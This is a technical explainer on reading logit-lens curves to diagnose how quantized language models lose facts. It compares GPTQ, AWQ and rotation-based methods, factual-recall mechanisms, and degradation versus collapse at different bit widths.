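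*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines probability and rank by recording whether a token belongs to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. The paper tracks the token that the model generates, because it aims to predict whether an answer is correct. When the model has lost the fact, that token is "Lyon", and its curve has to be kept separate from the curve for the correct answer, "Paris".

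The logit difference compares the target with one named competitor. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so changes in other tokens' logits do not affect it. In the degraded state, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 1.10 instead of 2.35, so the preference for the right capital has weakened but not reversed. This comparison does not show that the model answers "the". It is therefore best to compute differences against both a control token chosen beforehand and the model's actual wrong answer.

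A logit difference can also be split into contributions from each layer. If the divisor in the final normalization is fixed at its value for the last state, the target's final logit is the sum of contributions from the embedding and each attention and MLP update. Rana uses this method, called direct logit attribution, to compare how much different components raise a word's logit. Subtracting the competitor's contributions from the target's shows how much each component adds to the difference. Direct logit attribution preserves the strength of each update, unlike applying the lens to an update on its own.

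Entropy describes the whole distribution and needs no target token:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_v p_\ell(v) \log p_\ell(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Low entropy means that a few tokens hold most of the probability, but it does not show which ones. In the example, entropy is lowest after layer 1, where "the" has a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" has 0.06. Someone who took low entropy as a sign of knowledge would pick the layer where the model is furthest from the answer. Zhou and colleagues use the lowest-entropy layer in one of their repairs, so the target's rank at that layer is worth checking separately.

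Entropy can still help detect errors. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on the entropies of the attention updates, the MLP updates and the residual stream at every layer. Across three models and four datasets, it separated supported from false answers with scores between 0.81 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For lost facts, entropy is most useful alongside rank. When "Paris" ranks low, entropy helps show whether the model puts most of its probability on another token, such as "Lyon", or spreads it over thousands of tokens.

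### The formation layer

The formation layer reduces a rank curve to one number. It is the first layer from which the target token stays within a stated rank $k$ all the way to the output:

$$F_k = \min\{\ell : r_m \le k \text{ for every layer } m \text{ from } \ell \text{ to } L\}$$

where $r_m$ is the target's rank after layer $m$ and $L$ is the last layer. Suppose a five-layer model gives "Paris" ranks of 40, 1, 6, 1 and 1. The top-1 formation layer is 4, because the answer slips to sixth place after layer 3. The top-10 formation layer is 2. If the final rank is worse than $k$, the fact has no formation layer.

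The compressed model gets every fact in the failure subset wrong, so normally none of them has a top-1 formation layer, even if the answer ranked first at an earlier layer. The top-10 formation layer is more informative, but it is also undefined if, for example, "Paris" ranks first after layer 20 and ends up fifteenth. It helps to also report, for each fact, the best rank the target reached at any layer and the layer where it first reached that rank. These distinguish answers that ranked high and then dropped from answers that never ranked high.

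Any report of the average formation layer should include the share of facts that have no formation layer. If compression delays some answers and prevents others from forming at all, an average over the remaining facts may look almost normal. The delay should be measured only on facts that have a formation layer in both models.

### Summarizing many facts

Individual curves are noisy, so studies usually average them, and the choice of average can affect the conclusion. For example, suppose five facts have target probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.02, 0.001 and 0.000001 at some layer, with ranks of 1, 1, 3, 40 and 20,000.

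| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.30 |
| Median probability | 0.02 |
| Exponential of the mean log-probability | 0.006 |
| Mean rank | 4,009 |
| Median rank | 3 |

The mean probability mostly reflects the two successes, while the mean rank depends almost entirely on the worst failure. Chang and colleagues average the negative log-probability, which gives very improbable tokens a lot of weight and so suits their question about text the model predicts badly. For ranks, the median is usually a better choice than the mean, ideally reported with the range that covers the middle half of the facts.

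Averaging across facts can also obscure the layer at which each answer forms. If each answer's probability jumps from near zero to near one at a single layer, but that layer differs between facts, the mean rises smoothly, as if each answer formed gradually. A mean of 0.45 could come from every fact being at 0.45, or from half being at 0.90 and the rest at zero. Plotting the share of facts whose target is in the top 1 and the top 10 at each layer avoids some of this ambiguity. To compare two models, it is better to compute the difference for each fact and then summarize the differences, because both models are tested on the same facts.

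### Models with a rotated residual stream

Some quantization methods change the coordinates of the residual stream before rounding. They multiply every residual vector by a rotation matrix, which reduces outliers by mixing the entries. QuaRot does this with randomized matrices, while SpinQuant also trains rotations. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) combines such a rotation with further transformations.

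Rotation need not change what the full-precision model computes. It preserves a vector's length and therefore its root mean square, so when all the gains are 1, rotating before normalizing gives the same result as rotating after. A method can then merge the rotation and its inverse into the weight matrices on either side of the normalization. Unequal gains prevent this because they scale entries by different amounts, and the rotation mixes those entries. Folding the gains into the next matrix before rotating solves this problem.

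For the output head, this works as follows. Let $G$ be the diagonal matrix of final gains and $Q$ the rotation. The original logits are

$$z = W_U G \, \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

where rms is the root mean square. The rotated model carries $h' = Qh$ and uses the unembedding $W_U' = W_U G Q^\top$, with all final gains set to 1. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix and $\mathrm{rms}(Qh) = \mathrm{rms}(h)$, the logits are the same as before. Quantization then adds its errors to a model that is equivalent to the original but has different internal coordinates.

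In the three-token example, a quarter turn of the first two entries changes (2.0, 0.5, 0.8) into (−0.5, 2.0, 0.8). The matching unembedding rows are (0, 2, 0) for "Paris", (−2, 0, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 0, 2) for "the", and with them the probability of "Paris" is still 0.80. The original rows, which no longer match, would give "Rome" 0.85 and "Paris" 0.02. Someone using them would wrongly conclude that quantization had replaced "Paris" with "Rome", even though no weights had been rounded yet.

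For the same reason, vectors from the two models can't be compared directly. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, but it is only 0.13 between the original state and its rotated version here, even though the models give identical answers. Probabilities and ranks can be compared safely when each is computed with the matching head. If $Q$ is known, the vectors can be compared too, because multiplying the rotated ones by $Q^\top$ returns them to the original coordinates. Zhou and colleagues could use cosine similarity because ordinary GPTQ doesn't rotate the residual stream.

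FPTQuant rescales each token's residual vector as it passes through the model. Van Breugel and colleagues note that the final normalization removes this scale, so logit lens readings need no correction. But the vectors' lengths and the distances between them no longer match those of the original model.

Folding the gains without rotating leaves the residual vectors unchanged but moves the final normalization's gains into the unembedding. One model's normalization therefore cannot be used with the other's unembedding. Combining the original normalization with the folded unembedding applies the gains twice, while the opposite combination omits them.

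Interpretability software can introduce the same mismatch even without compression. In the TransformerLens library, the older HookedTransformer class folds normalization into the weights and centers some of them by default, while the newer TransformerBridge keeps Hugging Face's weights unchanged. A tutorial for the Tuned Lens library turns folding off when loading GPT-2 because the lens applies the final normalization itself. Loading the full-precision and compressed models through the same class with the same settings avoids differences unrelated to compression.

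## Reading the curves of the uncompressed model

A compressed model's answer curve is hard to interpret without the full-precision curve for the same fact. Suppose "Paris" enters the top ten after layer 24 of a 32-layer compressed model. If it did so after layer 17 in full precision, compression has delayed the answer, but if it did so after layer 23, the timing has barely changed. Full-precision curves also vary between facts, prompts and models. Some dip or fall near the end, which could be mistaken for compression damage if only the compressed model were examined.

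### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of factual recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked parts of the computation to see which ones mattered.

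In the early layers, the model adds many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token, whether or not they are needed to complete the prompt. For "Iron Man", the unembedding turned this vector into words like "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Close to half of the top 50 tokens were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Setting the early MLP updates at this position to zero cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

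The last position then gathers information, first from the words that express the relation and later from the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention update to the last position had the answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting one fact from many.

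This explains why a normal answer curve can stay flat through half the network. In "The capital of France is", the model may retrieve "Paris" at the token "France" many layers before that information reaches "is", the only position the curve covers.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a different final step in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. A few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) mostly carried the country's name to the last position, and a late MLP then pushed the residual stream towards the capital. In lens readings of 225 prompts, the country became noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10, counting from zero. A top guess of "France" at an intermediate layer can therefore be a normal step towards "Paris".

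Later work complicates this account. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), the model produces the answer by adding up separate contributions. Some attention heads respond to the subject, some to the relation and some to both. The relation heads raise the logits of many possible answers without favouring the right one, so they should raise the curves for "Paris" and the control token "Rome" together, and only the other heads would separate them. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that in multilingual models, MLPs as well as attention help extract the answer.

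The early stage also differs between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject and then restored the output of one component at a time. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention mattered more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence for Qwen is less consistent, because replacing the early attention outputs with noisy ones had little effect, and only blocking them entirely supported the result.

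Early attention has a plausible role even in the original account. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a study of athletes' names in which the first attention layers gathered the parts of a name at its last token, and MLPs then mapped the name to the athlete's sport. The general order, in which the model processes the subject first and the answer reaches the last position later, is better supported than the specific roles assigned to attention and MLPs. Evidence that damage to early MLPs causes lost facts in Llama may therefore not apply to Qwen.

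### Where the answer normally appears

Before the answer appears, the top guess is often a very common word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track four models' predictions on Wikipedia text. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, although these tokens make up only about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer. The lens is trained to imitate the final output, and this training alone might make it favour common words. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a version with a thousandth as many updates for the most frequent token, and found that the token still dominated the early layers.

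They also traced answers to factual questions that the models got right. One-token answers first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. For longer answers, the first token became the top prediction around layer 25 in both models. Once the model had produced that token, the remaining ones became the top prediction at earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens did so around layers 27, 20 and 12.

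Differences in answer length can be mistaken for a compression effect. If the failure subset contains more long names than the robust subset, its average curve will rise later even in full precision, so the two subsets should also match on the number of answer tokens.

Multiple-choice questions give a sharper transition. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to 100 questions from each of four datasets and ranked only the option letters. They looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice improved most. On most datasets, this was layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen's accuracy averaged 26% over the layers before the transition and 87% from the transition layer onward, close to its final 86%.

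The term "hard decision" is too strong for some of the other models. On the same dataset, Llama's accuracy averaged 63% from layer 18 onwards but ended at 80%, so later layers still changed many answers. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, Llama's largest improvement came at layer 23 instead. The definition also picks out a layer even when a curve rises gradually. Choosing among letters printed in the prompt also differs from recalling a word, because "B" can rank above the other three letters and still be far down the full vocabulary.

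Open answers often settle much later. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on answers that models gave with a probability of at least 95%. In 32-layer models, the top token settled only between layers 27 and 31. In Mistral-7B, the top token's lead over the second-ranked token stayed below 0.3 logits until layer 26, then grew past 4 logits within three layers.

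The table compares these results with Rana's readings from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| What the study measured | Lens | Model | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one-token answer first ranks first (Gupta and colleagues) | Tuned | Llama-3-8B | about 20 of 32 |
| Chosen letter's average rank improves most (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal) | Logit | Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 |
| Top token stops changing (Huang and colleagues) | Logit | Mistral-7B | 27–31 of 32 |
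| Target's probability rises from near zero (Rana) | Logit | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 of 28, counting from zero |

The two Mistral rows differ by at least seven layers, probably because one study compared four letters and the other the whole vocabulary. A published "normal" layer is therefore a poor baseline for a new experiment. The full-precision and compressed curves need to use the same lens, prompts and measure.

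The layout of the prompt can also affect the curve. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, gave a model several documents, one of which contained the answer. The gap between the layer where the correct token first ranked top and the layer from which it stayed top was widest when the relevant document was in the middle. Adding text around a factual prompt could likewise make the curve more or less steady, even with the same weights.

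### How late layers lower or rescue an answer

The last layers can weaken a correct answer. Lv and colleagues found that the final layer lowered the probability of correct predictions in GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models. Its attention heads added frequent tokens, and its MLP pushed the residual stream towards an average of the training text. They interpret this as a way to prevent overconfidence, since a confident mistake produces a high loss during training. An answer can therefore lose some probability in the final layer and still rank first.

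Rana's study includes a larger fall, but only when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told not to complete a phrase with the natural word. When the model followed this instruction, the forbidden word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then dropped. On prompts where the word was very likely to begin with, its probability ended at 0.22 on average. Without the instruction, it kept rising on the same prompts and reached 0.93. A fall after layer 25 would therefore be unusual for this model on an ordinary factual prompt.

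A word's probability can fall in a layer that raises its logit. When the model obeyed, the last layer's MLP added 9.7 logits to the forbidden word and its attention subtracted 1.2. The word still gained about 8.5 logits, so its probability likely fell because other words gained more. When the model disobeyed, the MLP added more (12.4) and attention subtracted less (0.8).

Late suppression also occurs in ordinary mistakes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of letter counting, found that separate classifiers could recover information about the correct count from the models' internal vectors. The final layer's MLP then removed about 7.5% of the probability on the correct count, while the final layer as a whole favoured the answer a simpler strategy would give.

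Not every model shows this pattern. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used 200 pairs of prompts in which a user stated either a correct or an incorrect opinion, and measured how strongly the lens readings differed between the two. The difference peaked at 73% of the depth in Gemma-2-2B and 94% in Mistral-7B. In both models, the peak was about twice the difference at the last layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference rose until the last layer.

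Late layers can also correct an error. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) examined answers whose lead dipped at middle depth and then recovered. Weakening the last 15% of layers led to errors mainly on items with large dips, which suggests that those layers had been correcting the answers. The result was clear for pairs of short prompts with one-token answers. With freely written answers, the difference was 50% versus 36% and could have been due to chance. If a compressed model gets such an item wrong, the dip may already have been present in the uncompressed model, and compression may have removed the late recovery.

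### Two forms of ordinary error

Uncompressed models also get facts wrong, and the explanations for their errors resemble those proposed for facts lost in compression. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) divided errors on ParaRel prompts by whether the model had retrieved the right answer at the subject. They applied the logit lens to the MLP updates at the subject's last token and recorded the best rank the right answer reached in any layer. They classed an error as weak retrieval if the answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary. Otherwise, the model had apparently retrieved the answer but failed to select it.

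| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Errors from weak retrieval | Errors from failed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The exact shares depend on a coarse cut-off, which for Llama-2 counts only ranks up to 320 as retrieved. Still, an intervention by Yu and colleagues supported the distinction. They added noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer, then swapped individual activations between the noisy and original runs. Early MLPs contributed most to the weak-retrieval errors, and upper attention layers contributed most to the failed selections.

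The failed selections were also easier to reverse. The wrong answer remained in only 45% of the noise samples, compared with 86% for weak retrieval. Quantization error differs from random noise on the subject, but it could plausibly also change the model's choice between close candidates, from wrong to right or from right to wrong. That would fit the earlier finding that compressed models gain some correct answers while losing others.

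Output entropy is a less reliable way to tell the two forms apart. Yu and colleagues describe the model as less certain in cases of weak retrieval, but the average entropy they report is lower for weak retrieval (4.54) than for failed selection (4.76), which suggests the opposite.

Both forms can produce the same flat answer curve. If the model never retrieves "Paris", attention can't move it to the last position. If the model retrieves "Paris" at "France" but attention moves something else, "Paris" doesn't appear at "is" either. Telling the two apart requires applying the logit lens at the subject's last token as well. That second reading needs its own baseline because even correct answers often rank low there.

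The curve of the model's own answer doesn't help spot an error. Huang and colleagues found that confident right and wrong answers settled at nearly the same depth and gained their leads in the same way. The curve of the correct token did differ. That token ranked first in 94.4% of the confident correct cases but only 3.8% of the confident errors, and it fell below rank 50 in over 35% of those errors. A late, steep rise for "Lyon" in a compressed model is therefore normal for a confident error.

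The facts a compressed model has lost need to be compared with the full-precision model's ordinary errors as well as its correct answers. If 22% of those errors showed weak retrieval but 60% of the lost facts did, that would suggest that compression particularly harms retrieval. Equal shares would be harder to interpret, because the ordinary errors include facts the full-precision model never learned, while it knew every lost fact. The facts that only the compressed model gets right are a better comparison here, since most of them are probably in the full-precision weights too.

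### What each curve shape means

The table gives a reasonable first reading of each curve's shape, whichever model the curve comes from, but it does not show whether the lens can be trusted in early layers.

| Shape of the target's curve | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Late rise** | The answer became readable at the last position in these layers. This is common for recalled facts. | The model may have retrieved the fact much earlier, at the subject. |
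| **Early rise** | The answer was readable well before the output, and later layers mostly kept or strengthened it. | The token may be a default guess that has little to do with the subject. |
| **Rise then fall** | The answer was readable, and later layers favoured something else or reduced the model's confidence. | The target may have lost support, or a rival may have gained more. |
| **Flat and low** | The answer never became readable at the last position. | The model may lack the fact, retrieve it too weakly, fail to move it, or hold it in a form that the lens misses. |

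An early rise is the easiest shape to overinterpret, because the token may be a default that the model favors whatever the prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' sentiment test, for example, Pythia defaulted to "positive" until the last layer on average. Plotting the same token on prompts where it would be wrong can reveal a default. If "Paris" rises just as early after "The capital of Peru is", its early rise on the France prompt is weak evidence that the model has recalled France's capital.

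It is best to classify each fact's curve before averaging. The full-precision model should also be run on a paraphrase of every prompt, to show how often a curve's shape changes without compression. If paraphrasing changes the curve's shape for 20% of facts, a similar share of changes after quantization is weak evidence of damage.

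## Reading the curves of a quantized model

When a quantized model loses a fact, the curve for the correct answer, such as "Paris", may rise as usual but end slightly below another token's curve, rise later and less far, or never rise. Zhou and colleagues give the fullest account of which pattern occurs at each precision.

The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, quantized with GPTQ to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. Each group of 128 weights shared one scale, and GPTQ used 128 passages of web text to estimate which errors matter. The main measurements were repeated with AWQ. Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B appear mostly in experiments on where the damage starts and how to undo it, so the curves and internal measurements described here are best read as results about Llama.

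### Where the correct answer ends up

On four relations, including capitals and professions, accuracy fell gradually from full precision to 4 bits and dropped to zero at 2 bits. At 4 bits, the correct answer slipped in the final ranking but usually stayed near the top, for example in the top five. At 2 bits, it fell to ranks in the thousands, and the model answered with very common tokens such as "the" or a full stop.

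Zhou and colleagues take the high 4-bit ranks as a sign that the model still holds the information. This is plausible, but the strength of the evidence depends on the relation. A model that has lost the information about someone's citizenship could still place the right country in the top five by ranking the few most common answers highly. This is much less likely with capitals, since there are about 200 of them. Comparing the answer's rank with that of a control token helps to detect such cases.

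They also describe the 2-bit ranks as close to random guessing, but a rank of a few thousand is much better than chance. A random ordering of Llama's 128,256 tokens would put the answer at about 64,000 on average. The better rank doesn't necessarily mean that any knowledge survived. A model that retained only word frequencies would still rank "Paris" above most of the vocabulary, which is full of rare fragments.

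### How the answer forms at each precision

The 8-bit answer curves nearly match the full-precision ones. At 4 bits, the curves for the robust subset also stay close to full precision. On the failure subset, the correct answer still emerges in the middle to late layers, but its probability stays lower and its rank improves more slowly. At 2 bits, the probability is near zero at every layer and the rank remains in the tens of thousands.

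AWQ produced similar curves. The 4-bit and 3-bit curves rose in the deeper layers but stayed below full precision, while the 2-bit curve was flat at zero. The heights of the AWQ and GPTQ curves are not directly comparable, because the failure subset was defined using GPTQ and the 4-bit AWQ model answered 28% of it correctly, which raises its average.

On the failure subset, the low final probability at 4 bits is partly a result of how the subset was chosen. The slower improvement in rank is more informative because it suggests that the answer was already behind before the last layers, so competition in those layers can't explain the whole loss.

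Zhou and colleagues describe a correct answer that is present until noise overtakes it. The curves are averages, so this may be true of only some of the lost facts. The share of lost facts whose correct answer reached the top 10 at any layer would help to settle this.

The flat 2-bit curve has a different weakness, because the layers before the last one could hold the answer in a form that the lens misses. Measurements of the components themselves provide separate evidence.

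### The two proposed failure modes

Zhou and colleagues based their two failure modes, signal degradation and computation collapse, on these curves and activation patching. They attribute signal degradation to rounding errors that accumulate as noise while the model's computation stays largely unchanged. In computation collapse, the errors are large enough to destroy the information in the early layers.

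Their 4-bit models show degradation and their 2-bit models show collapse, but they state that neither mode is strictly tied to a bit width. The terms describe the damage, so a badly quantized 4-bit model could collapse and a carefully quantized 2-bit model might only degrade.

*Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026), a survey of compression for small devices, adopts the distinction with the same caution about bit widths. It adds a third mode for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Rounding noise can change the router's scores and so send a token to different experts. A fact lost this way might have a flat answer curve even though every expert still works. For these models, it is worth recording which experts each prompt uses before and after quantization.

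### Attention and MLPs in the failing models

Zhou and colleagues compared the components of the quantized and full-precision models on the failure subset, mostly at the last token of the subject. Each neuron in a Llama MLP has a gate and contributes little when the gate's input is negative, so a change of sign can switch the neuron on or off. They counted these sign changes and compared the most active 1% of neurons in the two models. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

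They also compared the MLPs' outputs and the 50 directions along which the activations vary most. The last row of the table compares those directions in the full-precision model with the main directions of the quantization error.

| Measure | 4-bit GPTQ | 2-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Gate inputs that change sign | few | over 30% |
| Overlap of the most active neurons | high | about 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs | about 0.8 | near 0 |
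| Overlap of the main activation directions | over 0.8 | near 0 |
| Overlap of error directions with original directions | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |

Attention showed a similar contrast. At 4 bits, attention heads concentrated on particular tokens almost as sharply as in full precision. At 2 bits, they spread their attention widely in every layer and weighted the tokens very differently.

These differences are large, but neither column is quite as clear-cut as the names of the modes suggest. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the difference between them is 63% as long as either one, so the MLPs in the 4-bit model are noticeably off. The 2-bit model mostly activates the wrong neurons, but an overlap of 0.1 means that the two models still share about 26 of their 143 most active neurons per layer, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

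The overlap of 0.8 in the last row may show only that the original signal is missing from the quantized model's output, which the other rows already suggest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the 2-bit error interferes directly with the model's main features and is not random noise. However, they compute the error by subtracting the original activations from the quantized ones, so if the quantized model fails to produce the original signal, the error contains that signal with its sign reversed. For example, if the original output is (1, 0) and the quantized output is (0, 0.2), the error is (−1, 0.2). This error lies almost exactly along the original direction, although the quantized output has no component in that direction.

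In the 2-bit AWQ model, nearly 80% of the gate inputs in the middle layers changed sign. If positive and negative inputs were equally common, unrelated signs would differ about half the time, so 80% suggests a systematic shift rather than random noise. Both 2-bit models have flat answer curves, but they look different inside and may have broken in different ways.

### Loss curves on ordinary text

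Chang and colleagues applied the lens to running text instead of facts. They measured loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next tokens. From 10,000 web passages, they selected the 1,000 whose loss rose most after quantization and, for comparison, 1,000 from the half whose loss rose least. They computed the loss at each layer in the upper half of the network.

In full-precision Mistral-Nemo-12B, which has 40 layers counted from zero, loss on the large-error passages stayed above loss on the comparison passages until about layer 36, then fell steeply. The model ultimately predicted the large-error passages well, with a perplexity of 5.60 compared with 8.67 for all 10,000 passages, but it needed its last layers to do so. The other three models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also relied heavily on late layers for their large-error passages.

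With 3-bit AWQ, the loss on the large-error passages did not visibly diverge from the full-precision loss until layer 33. But restoring the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits helped only a little, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the main problem was error that had built up in the residual stream.

The lens can miss this build-up because neither model predicts the next token well in the earlier layers. If "Paris" ranks around 20,000th after layer 10 in both models, the lens gives little sign that one of them is already damaged. The two curves diverge at the first layer where the damage visibly affects the prediction, which may be well after the damage began.

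*Through a Compressed Lens* scored neurons in Qwen2.5-7B by how much each one raised the log-probability of the correct answer. After quantization, the scores fell most in the final two layers, and the paper concludes that quantization reduces the information stored there. This conclusion calls for the same caution, because a neuron's score also depends on its input. A late neuron may contribute less because earlier layers pass it a noisier vector, even if its own weights are nearly unchanged.

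### Residual size and normalization

The same quantization causes much larger errors on some passages than on others. Chang and colleagues found that the average length of a passage's residual vectors in the full-precision model helps predict its error. At the last layer, passages with shorter vectors tended to have larger errors after 3-bit quantization, with average correlations between −0.66 and −0.80 in the four models. This was unexpected, because large activations usually make the errors in quantized weights worse.

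Their explanation involves RMSNorm, which each layer applies to the residual vector before the MLP. Long residual vectors tend to be long because of a few very large entries, or outliers. These outliers raise the root mean square, so dividing by it shrinks all the other entries. The learned gains then shrink the largest outliers too, which leaves a short vector. As a result, a vector with weaker outliers is shorter than one with strong outliers before normalization but longer after it.

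For example, take two vectors with four entries and let the gain be 0.1 for the first entry and 1 for the others.

| | Residual vector | Length | After RMSNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong outlier | (10, 1, 1, 1) | 10.1 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.39 |
| Weak outlier | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 2.6 | (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76) | 1.32 |

The second vector is about a quarter as long as the first going in, but more than three times as long coming out. The MLP then multiplies it by quantized weights, so an error in those weights typically has a larger effect on the output.

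The gains in real models can be just as uneven. In layer 60 of Llama3-70B, the most active entry has a gain of about 0.02, while the median gain is about 0.20. In most upper layers of the models, the length after normalization correlated with the error in the MLP's output at more than 0.6. Chang and colleagues propose that this amplification repeats over many layers and adds up to a large final error.

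The account helps explain why different quantization methods do badly on the same passages, since the vector lengths come from the original model. It is still a hypothesis based largely on correlations, and it concerns average loss on web text. Whether a fact is lost depends on a few critical tokens, so averaging over a whole passage could hide what happens at those tokens.

This would be easy to test on facts, because the full-precision residual vectors are already available from the answer curves. Their lengths can be compared between lost facts and matched facts that the model kept. If the lost facts had shorter vectors at the subject or at the last position, the same mechanism could be at work. An error of a given size also changes the lens reading more when the residual vector is short, because of the final normalization.

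The account doesn't extend to computation collapse. Chang and colleagues left out precisions below 3 bits because perplexity at those precisions rose above 1,000 and accuracy on common-sense questions was close to chance, which made the source of the errors hard to identify.

### The middle step of two-hop questions

The answer curve covers only the last position, but a model may recall information at an earlier position and never output it. *Through a Compressed Lens* looked for such recall with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To answer by reasoning, the model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. The singer's name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

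The study read the residual vector at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". It measured entity recall with a score from earlier work, which is essentially the log-probability that the logit lens gives for the singer's name. Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes lowered this score across most layers.

The weaker recall does not seem to have reduced accuracy on the full questions. The reported accuracy stayed at 20.61% for the 7B model and went from 24.72% to 24.76% for the 14B model. Taken at face value, these results would mean that a lower lens reading is poor evidence of knowledge loss, because a model can have a lower reading and still answer as accurately as before.

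The accuracy figures may be wrong, however. For three of the four model sizes, the study reports the same three accuracies at 4 bits as at 8 bits with bitsandbytes, to two decimal places. Results from two differently quantized models are very unlikely to match this closely. If the 4-bit figures are really from the 8-bit models, they don't show whether the weaker recall at 4 bits led to more wrong answers.

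Results from the other methods give some evidence that the first step matters. AWQ lowered the 14B model's accuracy on this step, naming the intermediate person or thing, from 35.2% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on the full questions from 24.7% to 21.8%. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between first-step accuracy and performance on the full questions, though part of this correlation may reflect differences between model sizes rather than effects of quantization.

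The results for the 72B model are also odd. It answered only 9.2% of the full questions in full precision, less than half the 7B model's score, and improved to 11.1% with 4-bit GPTQ. A model of this size probably knows more of these facts than the 7B model, so the low score may reflect how it phrases its answers more than what it knows. The entity recall curves are still useful for seeing a fact before the model uses it, but the accuracies are too doubtful to show what a drop in recall means.

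### Two kinds of failure or one scale of damage

Comparing 4-bit and 2-bit models alone can't show that there are two kinds of failure. With round-to-nearest, going from 4 to 2 bits makes the rounding step seven times as wide, so damage that worsened steadily would also look like two different states. The 3-bit models are the natural place to look because they lie between the two.

Zhou and colleagues plot results for 3-bit GPTQ but say little about them. They classify 3-bit AWQ as a case of signal degradation. They also test Llama quantized with GPTQ on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

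| Test | Full precision | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

On MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%, the 3-bit model kept 63% of the full-precision model's margin above guessing. On GSM8K, it kept only 18% of the full-precision score. Its internal behavior resembled the 4-bit model's on both tests. Its main activation directions drifted away from those of the full-precision model at first, then partly recovered in deeper layers, while the 2-bit model's stayed unrelated to them throughout. A model's activations can therefore look only partly degraded even when it fails almost completely on one kind of task.

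The length of the answers may explain the gap. The median GSM8K answer in full precision had 77 tokens. If the model had a 98% chance of getting each token right and every token mattered, it would complete only 21% of such answers correctly. When a fact has a one-token answer, there are far fewer chances for noise to cause an error.

The follow-up study *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers the middle range much better. It tested 76 combinations of model, method and bit width on 11 benchmarks. The next table shows what share of their above-chance, full-precision score the Qwen3 models kept after GPTQ quantization.

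| Precision | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3-bit | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2-bit | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

The 8B Qwen3 model kept more of its score at 3 bits than the 0.6B model did at 4 bits. The quantization method also mattered. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 39% of its score with round-to-nearest and 89% with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The 3-bit results cover much of the range between mild and severe damage, as we would expect if damage were a continuum. At 2 bits, every size of Qwen3 failed, and larger models had almost no advantage.

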